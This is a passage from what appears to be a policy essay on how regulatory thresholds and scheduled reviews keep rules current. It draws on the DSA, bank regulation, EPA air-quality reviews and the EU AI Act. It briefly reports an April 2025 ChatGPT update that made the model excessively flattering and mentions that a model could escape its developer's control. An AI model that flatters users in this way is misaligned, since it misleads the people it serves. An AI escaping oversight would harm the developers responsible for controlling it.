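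In 2016 the House passed the bill by 419 votes to 0, as EPIC's *House Passes Narrow ECPA Update* (2016) reports. It never became law, and the 180-day wording is still in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. One obstacle was the Securities and Exchange Commission, which investigates financial fraud but cannot obtain warrants. It feared losing access to evidence. The court ruling and the Justice Department's policy have reduced the damage in criminal cases. But the text has remained law for at least two decades after its assumption stopped being true, although hardly anyone defends it.

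### The 45-million-user threshold

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) bases some legal duties on adoption. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU has additional duties, including risk assessments, independent audits and data access for outside researchers. The reasoning is that a service with that reach can harm society in ways that a smaller one cannot.

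The threshold is 10% of the EU's population. According to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the Commission must adjust the threshold if the population moves at least 5% from its 2020 level. So far the population has grown by only 2.7 million, or about 0.6%. This duty keeps the threshold at 10% but doesn't establish whether 10% is the right proportion. If a change in technology allowed services with five million users to do the same damage, the adjustment rule would not lower the threshold.

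Services have to publish their own user numbers every six months. The table shows OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT's search function. The first two come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

| Period ending | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
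| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI published its figure of 120.4 million monthly users on 22 October 2025. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* noted at the time that the stricter duties remained hypothetical because ChatGPT was not strictly a search service. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the Commission was still assessing ChatGPT's classification when the next figure came out in April 2026. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

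The duties will begin nearly fifteen months after OpenAI first published a number above the threshold. The gap is longer if measured from when usage passed the threshold, because a six-month average trails current usage when a service is growing quickly. Monthly usage probably passed 45 million before the end of March 2025, when the average was still 41.3 million.

ChatGPT's designation took ten months, mostly because officials had to decide what kind of service it was. The Commission designated the Chinese retailer Shein two months after it reported 108 million EU users in February 2024, because Shein was plainly an online marketplace. Even a good adoption measure depends on categories, and new technologies are the most likely to fit them badly.

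It is debatable whether the ChatGPT case shows that the DSA's categories are outdated. In its November 2025 review, the Commission found that they could keep up with fast-changing technology, but acknowledged that generative AI might require a rethink at the next evaluation, due two years later. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the designation confirms the law can cover services that did not exist when it was drafted. But they also point out that only some of ChatGPT's users use search, and that its chat function might fall under the duties only as a "related system". The law could cover ChatGPT because OpenAI had added web search to it. A chatbot with as many users but no search function would be harder to fit into the DSA's categories, although its effects on teenagers' mental health, for example, might be just as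 large.

### Ball's draft statute

A threshold for the United States could avoid that problem by naming AI developers directly. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy who worked in the White House in 2025, drafted one in the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). A developer with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would have to publish a specification of how its models should behave if minors might foreseeably use them. It would set out the rules the model must never break, how the model should resolve conflicting instructions, and what the developer does to protect minors. A developer of any size would have to publish one for a language model made mainly for children.

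Ball uses a different threshold for catastrophic risks. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months would have to publish a safety and security framework, even if it had no users. This division is sensible because the harm from how a chatbot interacts with children grows with the number of children who use it, but a single user can misuse a model to make a weapon, and a model can escape its developer's control before release.

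The draft averages monthly users over the preceding twelve months, which prevents one unusually busy month from triggering the duty. Averaging also delays the duty for the fastest-growing products. Suppose a new app gains five million users every month. It reaches 25 million in its fifth month, but the twelve-month average does not pass 25 million until the eleventh, when the app has 55 million. The developer then has 120 days to publish. The specification would appear ten months after the app reached 25 million users, when the app would have about 75 million.

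A shorter average, or a second threshold based on a single month, would cut that delay but cause more false alarms. The draft counts people who start an authenticated session or call the developer's system through another program, so it would probably miss anyone who uses a chatbot without logging in. It is also unclear whether a person using another company's app would count as a user of the model behind it. Ball would let the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the statute, decide how to count users, and a figure fixed in law needs an arrangement like this.

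### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares. If four suppliers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a hundred equal suppliers.

Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen customers have the same supplier, which is 30% in this example. That makes the index a reasonable measure of shared exposure. But it treats suppliers as independent, and rival products may share a dependency. For example, the products with 40% and 20% of the market might run on the same AI model, and every product except the smallest might run in the same company's data centres.

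| What customers depend on | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| Underlying model | 60, 30, 10 | 4,600 |
| Cloud provider | 90, 10 | 8,200 |

A customer who bought two of these products, one as a backup, could easily see both fail at once. Working out the lower rows requires information about contracts between companies, which is much harder to get than sales figures.

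Even the top row is uncertain for AI. In December 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that 40% of businesses' spending on language models went to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google. Its figures for 2023 were 12%, 50% and 7%. The squares of these shares add up to 2,693 for 2023 and 2,770 for 2025, so the three companies' contribution to the index barely changed even though the market had a new leader. A rule that named OpenAI as the supplier to watch would have gone out of date without the index showing it. These figures also cover only businesses, and a count of consumers would look very different because so many use ChatGPT.

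Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Those shares contribute 1,410 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the many smaller providers add little. Both sets of estimates are about a year old, and this market changes quickly.

The official threshold for a highly concentrated market has also changed. American merger guidelines set it at 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010, and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. A market that stayed at 2,000 throughout would have left the category in 2010 and re-entered it in 2023.

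### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank regulation uses a firm's size as a stand-in for the damage its failure would do. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision for banks with assets of at least $50 billion. Smaller banks complained, with some justice, that they were bearing the costs of rules designed for much larger ones. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules to keep for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

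Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Although the bank was below the $250 billion threshold, the government guaranteed all its deposits under an exception reserved for threats to the whole financial system. That decision contradicted the assumption behind the higher threshold, that a bank of this size could fail without endangering others.

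A concentration index for the banking industry would not have shown the risk of a run, because the bank held about 0.9% of American bank assets and so added less than one point to the index's 10,000-point scale. The risk came from concentration among its customers. Many were technology start-ups with the same investors, who told them to withdraw at the same time, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Either fact was a better indicator of a run than the bank's size.

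The bank's growth was also a signal, but the Federal Reserve categorized banks using an average of the last four quarters and then gave them time to adapt, so the bank would not have faced a Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. Ball's twelve-month average would also be slow to reflect rapid growth.

The threshold does not fully explain the failure. In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. But it also calculated that, under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The old rule would have revealed the shortfall at least two months before the run, though perhaps not soon enough to prevent it.

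### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed computers running Windows. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. It caused so much disruption because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that run essential services, and because they all received the update at nearly the same time. High-stakes use would have been a much better indicator of the risk than the number of machines. A regulator could have asked how many airlines and hospitals would stop working if one supplier failed overnight, and how long they would take to recover.

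AI services have a similar weakness, since a developer can change the model behind its products for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. Users had no obvious sign of a problem because nothing crashed. A staged release, in which a small share of customers gets each update first, limits how many people a faulty update reaches, even when one supplier dominates the market.

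Financial regulators in the EU have started to collect the missing data. Since January 2025, banks and insurers have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. Supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on. Such a register could cover AI too, if it recorded which model each product uses as well as who sells it.

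### Outdated rules or higher stakes

Greater exposure always raises the stakes, but it makes a rule outdated only if the rule depends on exposure staying low. Suppose a law exempts small AI products from an annual safety audit that costs $10 million and prevents one serious injury a year for every million users. For a product with one million users, the audit would cost $10 million per injury prevented, and the exemption is defensible. If the product grows to 100 million users, the cost falls to $100,000 per injury prevented, and the exemption becomes hard to justify even though the product is no more dangerous per user.

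Concentration can also make a rule ineffective by removing people's alternatives. Suppose a suitable candidate applies to ten employers, each using software that wrongly rejects one suitable candidate in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it always gives the same verdict, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a regulator that checked employers one at a time would find no difference. But in the second case, a law that relies on rejected candidates being able to apply elsewhere no longer protects them.

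Most rules don't assume a particular level of adoption. A ban on selling people's medical records is as sound for a chatbot with a billion users as for one with a thousand, though breaking it would do more damage with a billion. If a regulator treated ChatGPT's billionth user as an alarm for every rule that applied to ChatGPT, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would both be 100%, so the alarm would be no better than chance at identifying which rules need revisiting.

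Adoption levels and vendor concentration are more useful for choosing which rules to review than for showing that a rule has failed. A regulator with time for ten reviews should probably start with the rules that affect the most people, because an undetected fault in those rules would do the most harm. For a change in adoption or concentration to be evidence against a particular rule, lawmakers would have to state the rule's assumptions when they write it, for example that an exemption presupposes fewer than five million users, or at least three suppliers that don't share a model. Regulators would then know which thresholds to watch.

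## How pre-committed reviews have worked outside AI

Writing down a rule's assumptions achieves little if nobody has to act when one of them fails. Legislatures have four devices for forcing a review or a change. A calendar review requires an authority to re-examine a rule by a set date. An event-triggered review requires this after a specified event, such as an accident or a measurement reaching a threshold. A formula ties the strength of a rule to a measurement, so the duty changes when the measurement does. A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

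| Device | What starts it | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | A date | The old rule stays |
| Event-triggered review | An event or measurement | The old rule stays |
| Formula | A change in a measurement | The rule changes anyway |
| Sunset clause | A date | The rule lapses |

Under either kind of review, an outdated rule stays in force unless someone acts to change it. A sunset clause ends a rule unless it is renewed, so inaction can remove a sound one. A formula that officials cannot override is an automatic trigger, so any measurement error carries over into the law.

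### A search for rules that adapt

American presidents have often told agencies to review their existing rules, including Carter in 1978, Reagan in 1981, George H. W. Bush in 1992 and Clinton in 1993. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for the results of these four efforts and found that only Bush's, which gave agencies 90 days to examine all their rules, had left a public record. An economist who had advised Bush on regulatory reform later wrote that it was hard to identify any specific changes the review had produced.

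McCray and colleagues began their survey with two government lawyers' summary of the reports that nearly 40 agencies had sent to Bush. They found 11 initiatives there worth examining, got 12 more by asking administrative lawyers and agency staff, and added nine government-wide efforts, for a total of 32.

McCray and colleagues then checked whether each of the 32 initiatives had taken place and had dealt with the substance of rules rather than paperwork. More than half failed. Six of those that failed were agencies' promises to review their rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these review cycles had happened. They also could not confirm that the FAA had gone ahead with a plan to ask the public for its "worst three" rules. In 2002 the White House budget office reported that the public had nominated 71 rules for reconsideration and that it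 had put 23 of them in its top category, but it had apparently dropped the exercise by 2004.

The other screen was for planned adaptation, which requires both a prior commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the re-evaluation. Some agencies had changed rules without studying their effects. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, had published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

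Five programmes passed both screens:

- the Environmental Protection Agency's five-year reviews of air-quality standards
- aviation safety, where the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA makes the rules
- the FDA's monitoring of medicines already on sale
- recommended daily allowances of nutrients for people
- nutrient requirements for farm animals, pets and laboratory animals

In aviation, accidents trigger the reviews. Nobody can schedule an accident, so planning means keeping investigators ready to leave at short notice. By the time of the survey, the NTSB had made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities had carried out more than 80% of them. McCray and colleagues considered the FDA's programme a weak example because it depended on doctors' voluntary reports.

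The nutrition programmes show how losing funding can disrupt regular reviews. A panel at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, used to update the recommended dietary allowances for people about every five years. In 1995 it lost its core funding from the National Institutes of Health, and since then it has had to find sponsors for each review. The review of vitamin D and calcium that began in 2008 needed sponsorship from nine government agencies, two of them Canadian.

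McCray and colleagues collected their cases informally and called the survey exploratory, so five out of 32 shouldn't be read as a success rate. Agencies may also have carried out reviews without leaving a record that they could find. And they didn't compare these five programmes with similar rules that had no planned reviews, so we can't tell from the survey how much better the adaptive rules turned out. The survey does show that such programmes can last for decades, and that an agency's announcement of a review cycle is poor evidence that reviews will follow.

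### Air quality and the five-year deadline

The air-quality programme is the most developed of the five. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for six common pollutants at a level that protects public health with a margin of safety. In 1977 Congress also required the agency to complete "a thorough review" of the science and the limits by the end of 1980 and every five years after that (quoted in full in the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). According to McCray and colleagues, the review requirement was a last-minute detail in a compromise between the House and the Senate.

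In a typical review, EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and an outside panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks their summary. EPA policy staff then assess whether the limit should change. The committee makes its own recommendation, members of the public comment on a proposal, and the head of the EPA decides. The head can reject the committee's advice but must explain why.

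GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that the EPA had reviewed only one of six standards by the first deadline, at the end of 1980. It finished two more about four years late and expected to finish the other three in 1989. Internal and external reviews took a long time, managers waited for new studies, and the agency's leaders kept changing. GAO also found that the EPA knew which scientific questions were open for each pollutant but had not systematically matched them to research projects, and a review deadline does little good if nobody commissions the evidence in time.

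Lawsuits often pushed the EPA to finish overdue reviews. Advocacy groups and 11 states sued over a review of airborne particles that was due in 2011, and the EPA signed the new standard on 14 December 2012, the date set by a court order and a settlement. *Air Quality* (Esworthy, 2015) notes that this review covered studies available up to mid-2009, so the new limit was already about three and a half years behind the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Issues in the 114th Congress* describes a similar court order to finish the ozone review by October 2015.

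The reviews were late, but they corrected more than the numerical limits. The table combines EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* with the later decisions on fine particles.

| Year of decision | Particles counted | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | All suspended particles | 75 |
| 1987 | Up to 10 micrometres across | 50 |
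| 1997 | Up to 2.5 micrometres across | 15 |
| 2012 | Up to 2.5 micrometres across | 12 |
| 2024 | Up to 2.5 micrometres across | 9 |

Policymakers in 1971 worried about visible black smoke, so they limited the total weight of particles in the air. Research then showed that smaller particles had the strongest links to illness. Lowering the limit would have left the EPA measuring the wrong thing, so it twice changed which particles it measured.

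Congress made this easier by giving the EPA more money for particle research than it had asked for. The National Academies guided a ten-year programme on the questions the coming reviews would have to answer. The stakes were large. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean-air rules produced three-quarters of the measured benefits of federal regulation, and that particle controls produced 90% of those. Such estimates are very uncertain, but together they imply that particle controls produced about two-thirds of all the measured benefits.

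No one can know whether the EPA would have redefined the problem as quickly without the reviews, and with them it still took 26 years. But US export officials kept their MTOPS measure for five years after official reviewers had told them to drop it, even though computers change much faster than human biology.

### Six overdue reviews

In December 2020 the EPA completed a review of its particle pollution standards and kept the annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Its advisory committee had not reached a consensus. After the change of president in 2021, the agency added newer studies to its summary of the science. The committee then agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, a majority favoured 8 to 10, and in 2024 the EPA chose 9. In November 2025, after another change of president, the EPA asked the court to strike down its own rule, arguing partly that a revision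 ahead of schedule needed the same thorough review as a scheduled one.

In June 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's 2024 fine particulate matter standard. The court called the agency's duty to review the standard every five years "an action-forcing device" and held that the EPA may also act sooner, with a narrower review of the studies that matter most. The judges reasoned that requiring a full review each time would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, expects the ruling to help the EPA revise standards faster when evidence emerges.

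Twenty-five states have asked the Supreme Court to overturn the EPA's early revision. The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* argues that quick revisions give too much weight to changing policy views and too little to rigorous science. The objection has some force, since the EPA's position has changed with each of the last two presidents. But setting a deadline for review while allowing earlier action seems sensible for any subject in which knowledge arrives unevenly. The agency must still give reasons for an early revision that can survive in court, and the EPA did so here.

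Changing the limit doesn't clean the air by itself, because the EPA must then identify the areas that exceed the new limit so that states can plan how to reduce pollution there. The EPA missed its two-year deadline for this step, and in July 2026 a federal court gave it until early 2027 (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*).

The other five pollutants are in a worse position. *NAAQS* (2026), an April summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, lists the last review of each.

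| Pollutant | Last review completed | Next review due |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 2016 |
| Lead | 2016 | 2021 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2023 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2025 |

Fine particles probably belong on this list too. The EPA admits that its 2024 revision did not involve a thorough review, and the court held that acting early does not excuse the agency from its duty to complete a review every five years. The last full review of particles was in 2020, so another was due by the end of 2025.

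Anyone can sue to enforce these deadlines, and environmental groups used to do so regularly. According to Jenner & Block, they have stopped because they expect that a review by the current EPA would produce a result they dislike. Private enforcement of a review duty works only while someone with the means to sue expects to gain from the outcome. A legislature that wants reviews under every government needs another enforcer, or a consequence that takes effect automatically when a deadline is missed.

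A review can also meet its deadline without achieving much. In April 2020 the head of the EPA told the advisory committee that he would finish the ozone review that year. He acknowledged that this would leave many of the committee's more substantial comments on the science unaddressed, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Ozone*. On the last day of 2020, the EPA kept the limit at 70 parts per billion, the level set in 2015. It announced a reconsideration ten months later, and in 2023 most members of a largely new committee recommended 55 to 60. The EPA responded by starting another full review, which was still at an early stage in April 2026, and the limit is still 70.

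Scheduled reviews can lead to quick changes in international rules. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires governments to reassess its controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons. In 1990 governments agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could move that quickly partly because a large enough majority can tighten the controls on chemicals already in the treaty, and the change then binds every member without a new round of ratification. It also helped that the science was unusually clear and that manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Even so, a review is more useful when those who receive its findings can act on them without passing a new law.

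### Keeping the learners apart from the rule-makers

In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, one body assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. For example, the NTSB works out why an aircraft crashed, while the FAA licenses aircraft. Four of the five involve the National Academies, which do not let a sponsor choose a panel's members or approve its draft report. Separating the roles helps because people who didn't write a rule have no past decision to defend, so they can more easily conclude that it rests on a mistake.

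The air-quality committee has used this freedom. The Congressional Research Service (2007) described it as "sharply critical" of several EPA decisions. But the head of the EPA appoints its members, and recent heads have used that power extensively. In 2018 the EPA announced that it would speed up its reviews and, at the same time, disbanded an expert panel that had advised on particles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*. In 2021 a new head dismissed the whole committee and appointed a largely new one. Since 2025 the agency has rebuilt it again, mostly with people from industry and state environmental offices.

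This makes the committee's change of position on particles hard to interpret. Most of the members who unanimously rejected the limit of 12 had not served on the committee that split over it. New studies had appeared in the meantime and may well explain the difference, but an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from the studies and how much from the new members. Fixed, staggered terms, or appointments by someone other than the regulator, would have made the committee's verdict more informative.

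The regulators had not asked for these arrangements. Congress imposed the air-quality reviews on the EPA and made the NTSB independent after the DC-10 disaster. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules, let alone reviews of old ones. Regulators also have a legitimate reason for reluctance, because a company may see little point in complying with a rule that might soon disappear.

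Even the groups that fight over every new rule seldom campaign for later reviews. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps changing, and that campaigners fear losing repeated contests to better-funded opponents. At a 2016 conference summarised in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), Kenneth Oye, who co-wrote the survey, added that companies expect revisions to make rules stricter but not looser. Agencies will therefore probably not create demanding reviews on their own, and few outsiders will press them to.

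When a government treats a rule as permanent, researchers and their funders have little reason to study the questions behind it. If they know when the rule will be reviewed, they know when their results could matter, and they may produce some of the evidence that the review will need.

Setting a review date and having good evidence do not remove politics from the decision. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy standards for cars up to 2025 and scheduled a mid-term review. The IRGC report describes how oil prices then fell far below what officials had assumed, which put the original cost-benefit case at risk. A review should examine failed assumptions like this one. The EPA finished the review early, in January 2017, and decided to keep the standards. A new president took office about a week later, and in April 2018 his EPA withdrew that decision and declared the same standards too strict.

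### A formula for bank capital

A formula can avoid some of these arguments by setting in advance how a rule will respond. The best-known attempt concerns bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks tend to lend too freely in a boom and cut back in a bust, which makes both worse. In 2010 the Basel Committee, where bank regulators from the main financial centres agree on common standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks build up this extra capital while credit is growing fast and may use it in a downturn.

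The committee's guide for setting the buffer works as follows:

1. Divide the total borrowing of households and non-financial companies by the country's GDP.
2. Estimate the long-term trend of that ratio, using only the data available at the time.
3. Subtract the trend from the ratio. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points.
4. Set the buffer at zero if the gap is below 2 and at 2.5% if it is above 10. In between, the buffer is 2.5% × (*gap* − 2) / 8.

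If borrowing is 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 percentage points. The buffer is then 1.25%, because 6 is halfway between 2 and 10. This percentage applies to a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A bank with $200 billion of such assets would need another $2.5 billion of capital.

The credit gap had a good record when the committee chose it. Mathias Drehmann, Claudio Borio and Kostas Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, compared it with property prices, bank profits and other candidates in a 2011 study of past crises in several dozen countries. Among the indicators that caught at least two-thirds of crises within three years, the credit gap had the fewest false alarms relative to its hits. This is far better evidence than exists for most leading indicators, because the economists counted false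 alarms as well as famous crises. But they fitted the formula to past crises, including the 2008 crisis that prompted the search.

The indicator performed less well later. In early 2016 China's gap was about 30, three times the upper threshold, and Canada's was about 12. Neither country had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years. One could argue that the warning for China was early, since a severe property slump began there in 2021, but it was false by the three-year standard used to select the indicator.

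The pandemic showed that a fall in GDP can widen the gap even when borrowing doesn't grow. Suppose GDP falls by 5% in the example above while borrowing stays the same. The ratio rises from 160% to 168%, the trend barely moves, and the gap jumps from 6 to about 14 percentage points. The formula now requires the full 2.5%, so the bank has to find another $2.5 billion during a recession. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina had warned in 2011 that the gap often rises when growth is weak, and that following it mechanically could make downturns worse.

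The gap can also stay too low to trigger a buffer for years after a big boom, because the boom raises the estimated trend and even rapid borrowing may then look low by comparison. Britain's gap was far below zero in the late 2010s, so the formula gave a buffer of zero. The Bank of England raised the buffer to 1% anyway, which left it room to cut the buffer to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending.

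Another weakness is that the trend changes as new data arrive. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in 2011 that revisions to the American gap were about as large as the gap itself. A regulator could therefore impose a buffer in response to an apparent boom that disappears when later data arrive.

The Basel Committee had anticipated part of this and made the formula a non-binding starting point. National regulators must consider the gap, but they can weigh other evidence and must explain their decisions. They normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase in required capital, while a cut takes effect at once. Discretion is especially important for cuts, because the gap falls slowly after a crisis begins and banks need relief immediately.

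Discretion favors leaving the buffer low, because the cost of raising it is immediate and the benefit may never become visible. The United States has kept its buffer at zero since the rule took effect there in 2016. When an indicator misses too much, adopting a more cautious default can work better than refining the formula. Several other countries, including Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, have responded to the gap's unreliability by aiming for a buffer of about 2% in normal times, which they can cut in an emergency even if they didn't predict it.

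### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause puts more pressure on a legislature than a review does, because the rule expires if nobody acts. The IRGC report recommends such clauses to stop rules from becoming outdated, but legislators have often renewed expiring rules with little scrutiny. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 and kept it in force, by regularly renewing it and passing new versions, until a permanent law replaced it in 2000.

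The USA PATRIOT Act gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended another, which let the government demand business records. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using this power to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. The next expiry date, in June 2015, forced a vote, and Congress banned the bulk collection. The earlier deadlines had achieved much less because most members did not know how the government was using the power. This fits McCray and colleagues' view that a review needs both evidence, which here came from the leak, and an occasion to act on it, which the sunset clause provided.

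Frequent deadlines can do damage even when the legislature always renews. Congress several times let an American tax credit for wind power lapse and then restored it. Installations of new turbines fell by more than 70% in 2000, 2002 and 2004, each time after a lapse. Developers were reacting to the expiry dates, and there is little sign that Congress learned anything about wind power from the lapses.

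American states provide the broadest test of pre-committed reviews. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that would close state agencies unless legislators renewed them, and within about five years 36 states had similar laws. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of staff time, and licensed professions often lobbied hard to keep the agencies that licensed them, since licensing also limits competition.

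Texas has had more success. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has permanent staff who study each agency, usually once every 12 years, and publish recommendations before legislators vote. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 others. The legislature adopts most of the commission's proposals, so many surviving agencies also change. Some of those closures would probably have happened anyway, and Texas is only one state, which chose to invest in the process. But the contrast with the states that gave up suggests the staff matter at least as much as the expiry date.

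Expiry dates have also given legislatures a reliable opportunity to pass other reforms. The FDA's power to collect fees from drug companies, which fund much of its reviewing, expires every five years. Congress cannot easily ignore the renewal, and in 2007 it used the renewal bill to pass the drug-safety reform that followed Vioxx. A legislature that struggles to find time for technical rules may value such an opportunity even if the expiring rule needs no change.

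Politicians can also use the threat of expiry to pursue unrelated goals. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was due to expire, though hardly anyone wanted it to. The lieutenant governor held up the bill renewing it to force a special session on other matters, including a bill about which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the board, whose future had been uncertain for several weeks.

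## Review clauses in current AI laws

Most AI laws that provide for their own review set a date for it. They name the official responsible and the subject, but usually don't specify what anyone must do with the findings. The EU's AI Act has the most elaborate set of these clauses and has produced one finished review. SB 53, California's law on the AI models trained with the most computing power, requires its first review by 1 January 2027.

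### The AI Act's calendar

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to change the list of banned AI practices and the list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing. The Commission reviews everything else less often. The table's last column shows how long the duties for high-risk systems will have applied by each date, accounting for the delay the EU agreed in July 2026. "Products" here means AI in goods that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

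| Subject of review | First due | Repeats | Time high-risk duties will have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and high-risk uses | 2025 | Every year | None before December 2027 |
| Areas of high-risk use, transparency duties, supervision | August 2028 | Every four years | 8 months for listed uses, none for products |
| Powers of the Commission's AI Office | August 2028 | No | 8 months for listed uses, none for products |
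| Voluntary codes of conduct | August 2028 | Every three years | 8 months for listed uses, none for products |
| The whole Act | August 2029 | Every four years | 20 months for listed uses, 12 for products |
| Enforcement | August 2031 | No | 44 months for listed uses, 36 for products |

Article 112 requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", and the Commission itself decides whether they are. It must take into account developments in technology, the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights, and progress in the information society. Private parties can almost never sue an EU institution for failing to publish a report, so campaigners cannot enforce the review dates the way American environmental groups once enforced the air-quality reviews.

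The Commission can add a high-risk use by delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The use must fall within one of the Act's eight existing areas and be at least as dangerous as the uses already listed. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a high risk. Adding a ban or a ninth area requires full legislation.

The yearly reviews continue as long as the Commission holds this delegated power. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps the power on a five-year term from August 2024. The term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Unlike a sunset clause, this arrangement lets the reviews continue if lawmakers do nothing.

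### The first yearly review

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the first yearly assessment was due by about August 2025. The Commission adopted it on 20 May 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials consulted the member states and the public, and sorted 3,791 entries from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The entries covered January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest were almost a year old when the assessment appeared.

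Most member states saw no need to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and many thought it was too early to judge because enforcement had not begun. The consultation drew 547 responses. Just over 10% asked for further bans, and around 20% wanted changes to the high-risk uses. The Commission counted people who left these questions blank as satisfied with the current lists, so it is unclear from the figures how many approved of them.

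Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 10% more concerned products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Officials also set aside deepfakes that the Act's labelling rules would cover and entries about hypothetical risks. That left about 30%, or some 1,100 entries, for closer study. Roughly two-thirds of these related to the bans and the rest to the high-risk uses.

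The Commission acknowledges that the database is incomplete and unverified, and that many summaries were too short to classify, so it mostly writes of a "substantial part" or a "small part" instead of giving exact proportions. It also had no measure of exposure. The Commission could use the exercise to find a type of harm that the lists had missed, but not to tell whether any harm was becoming more common. No count of incidents would have obliged it to recommend a change.

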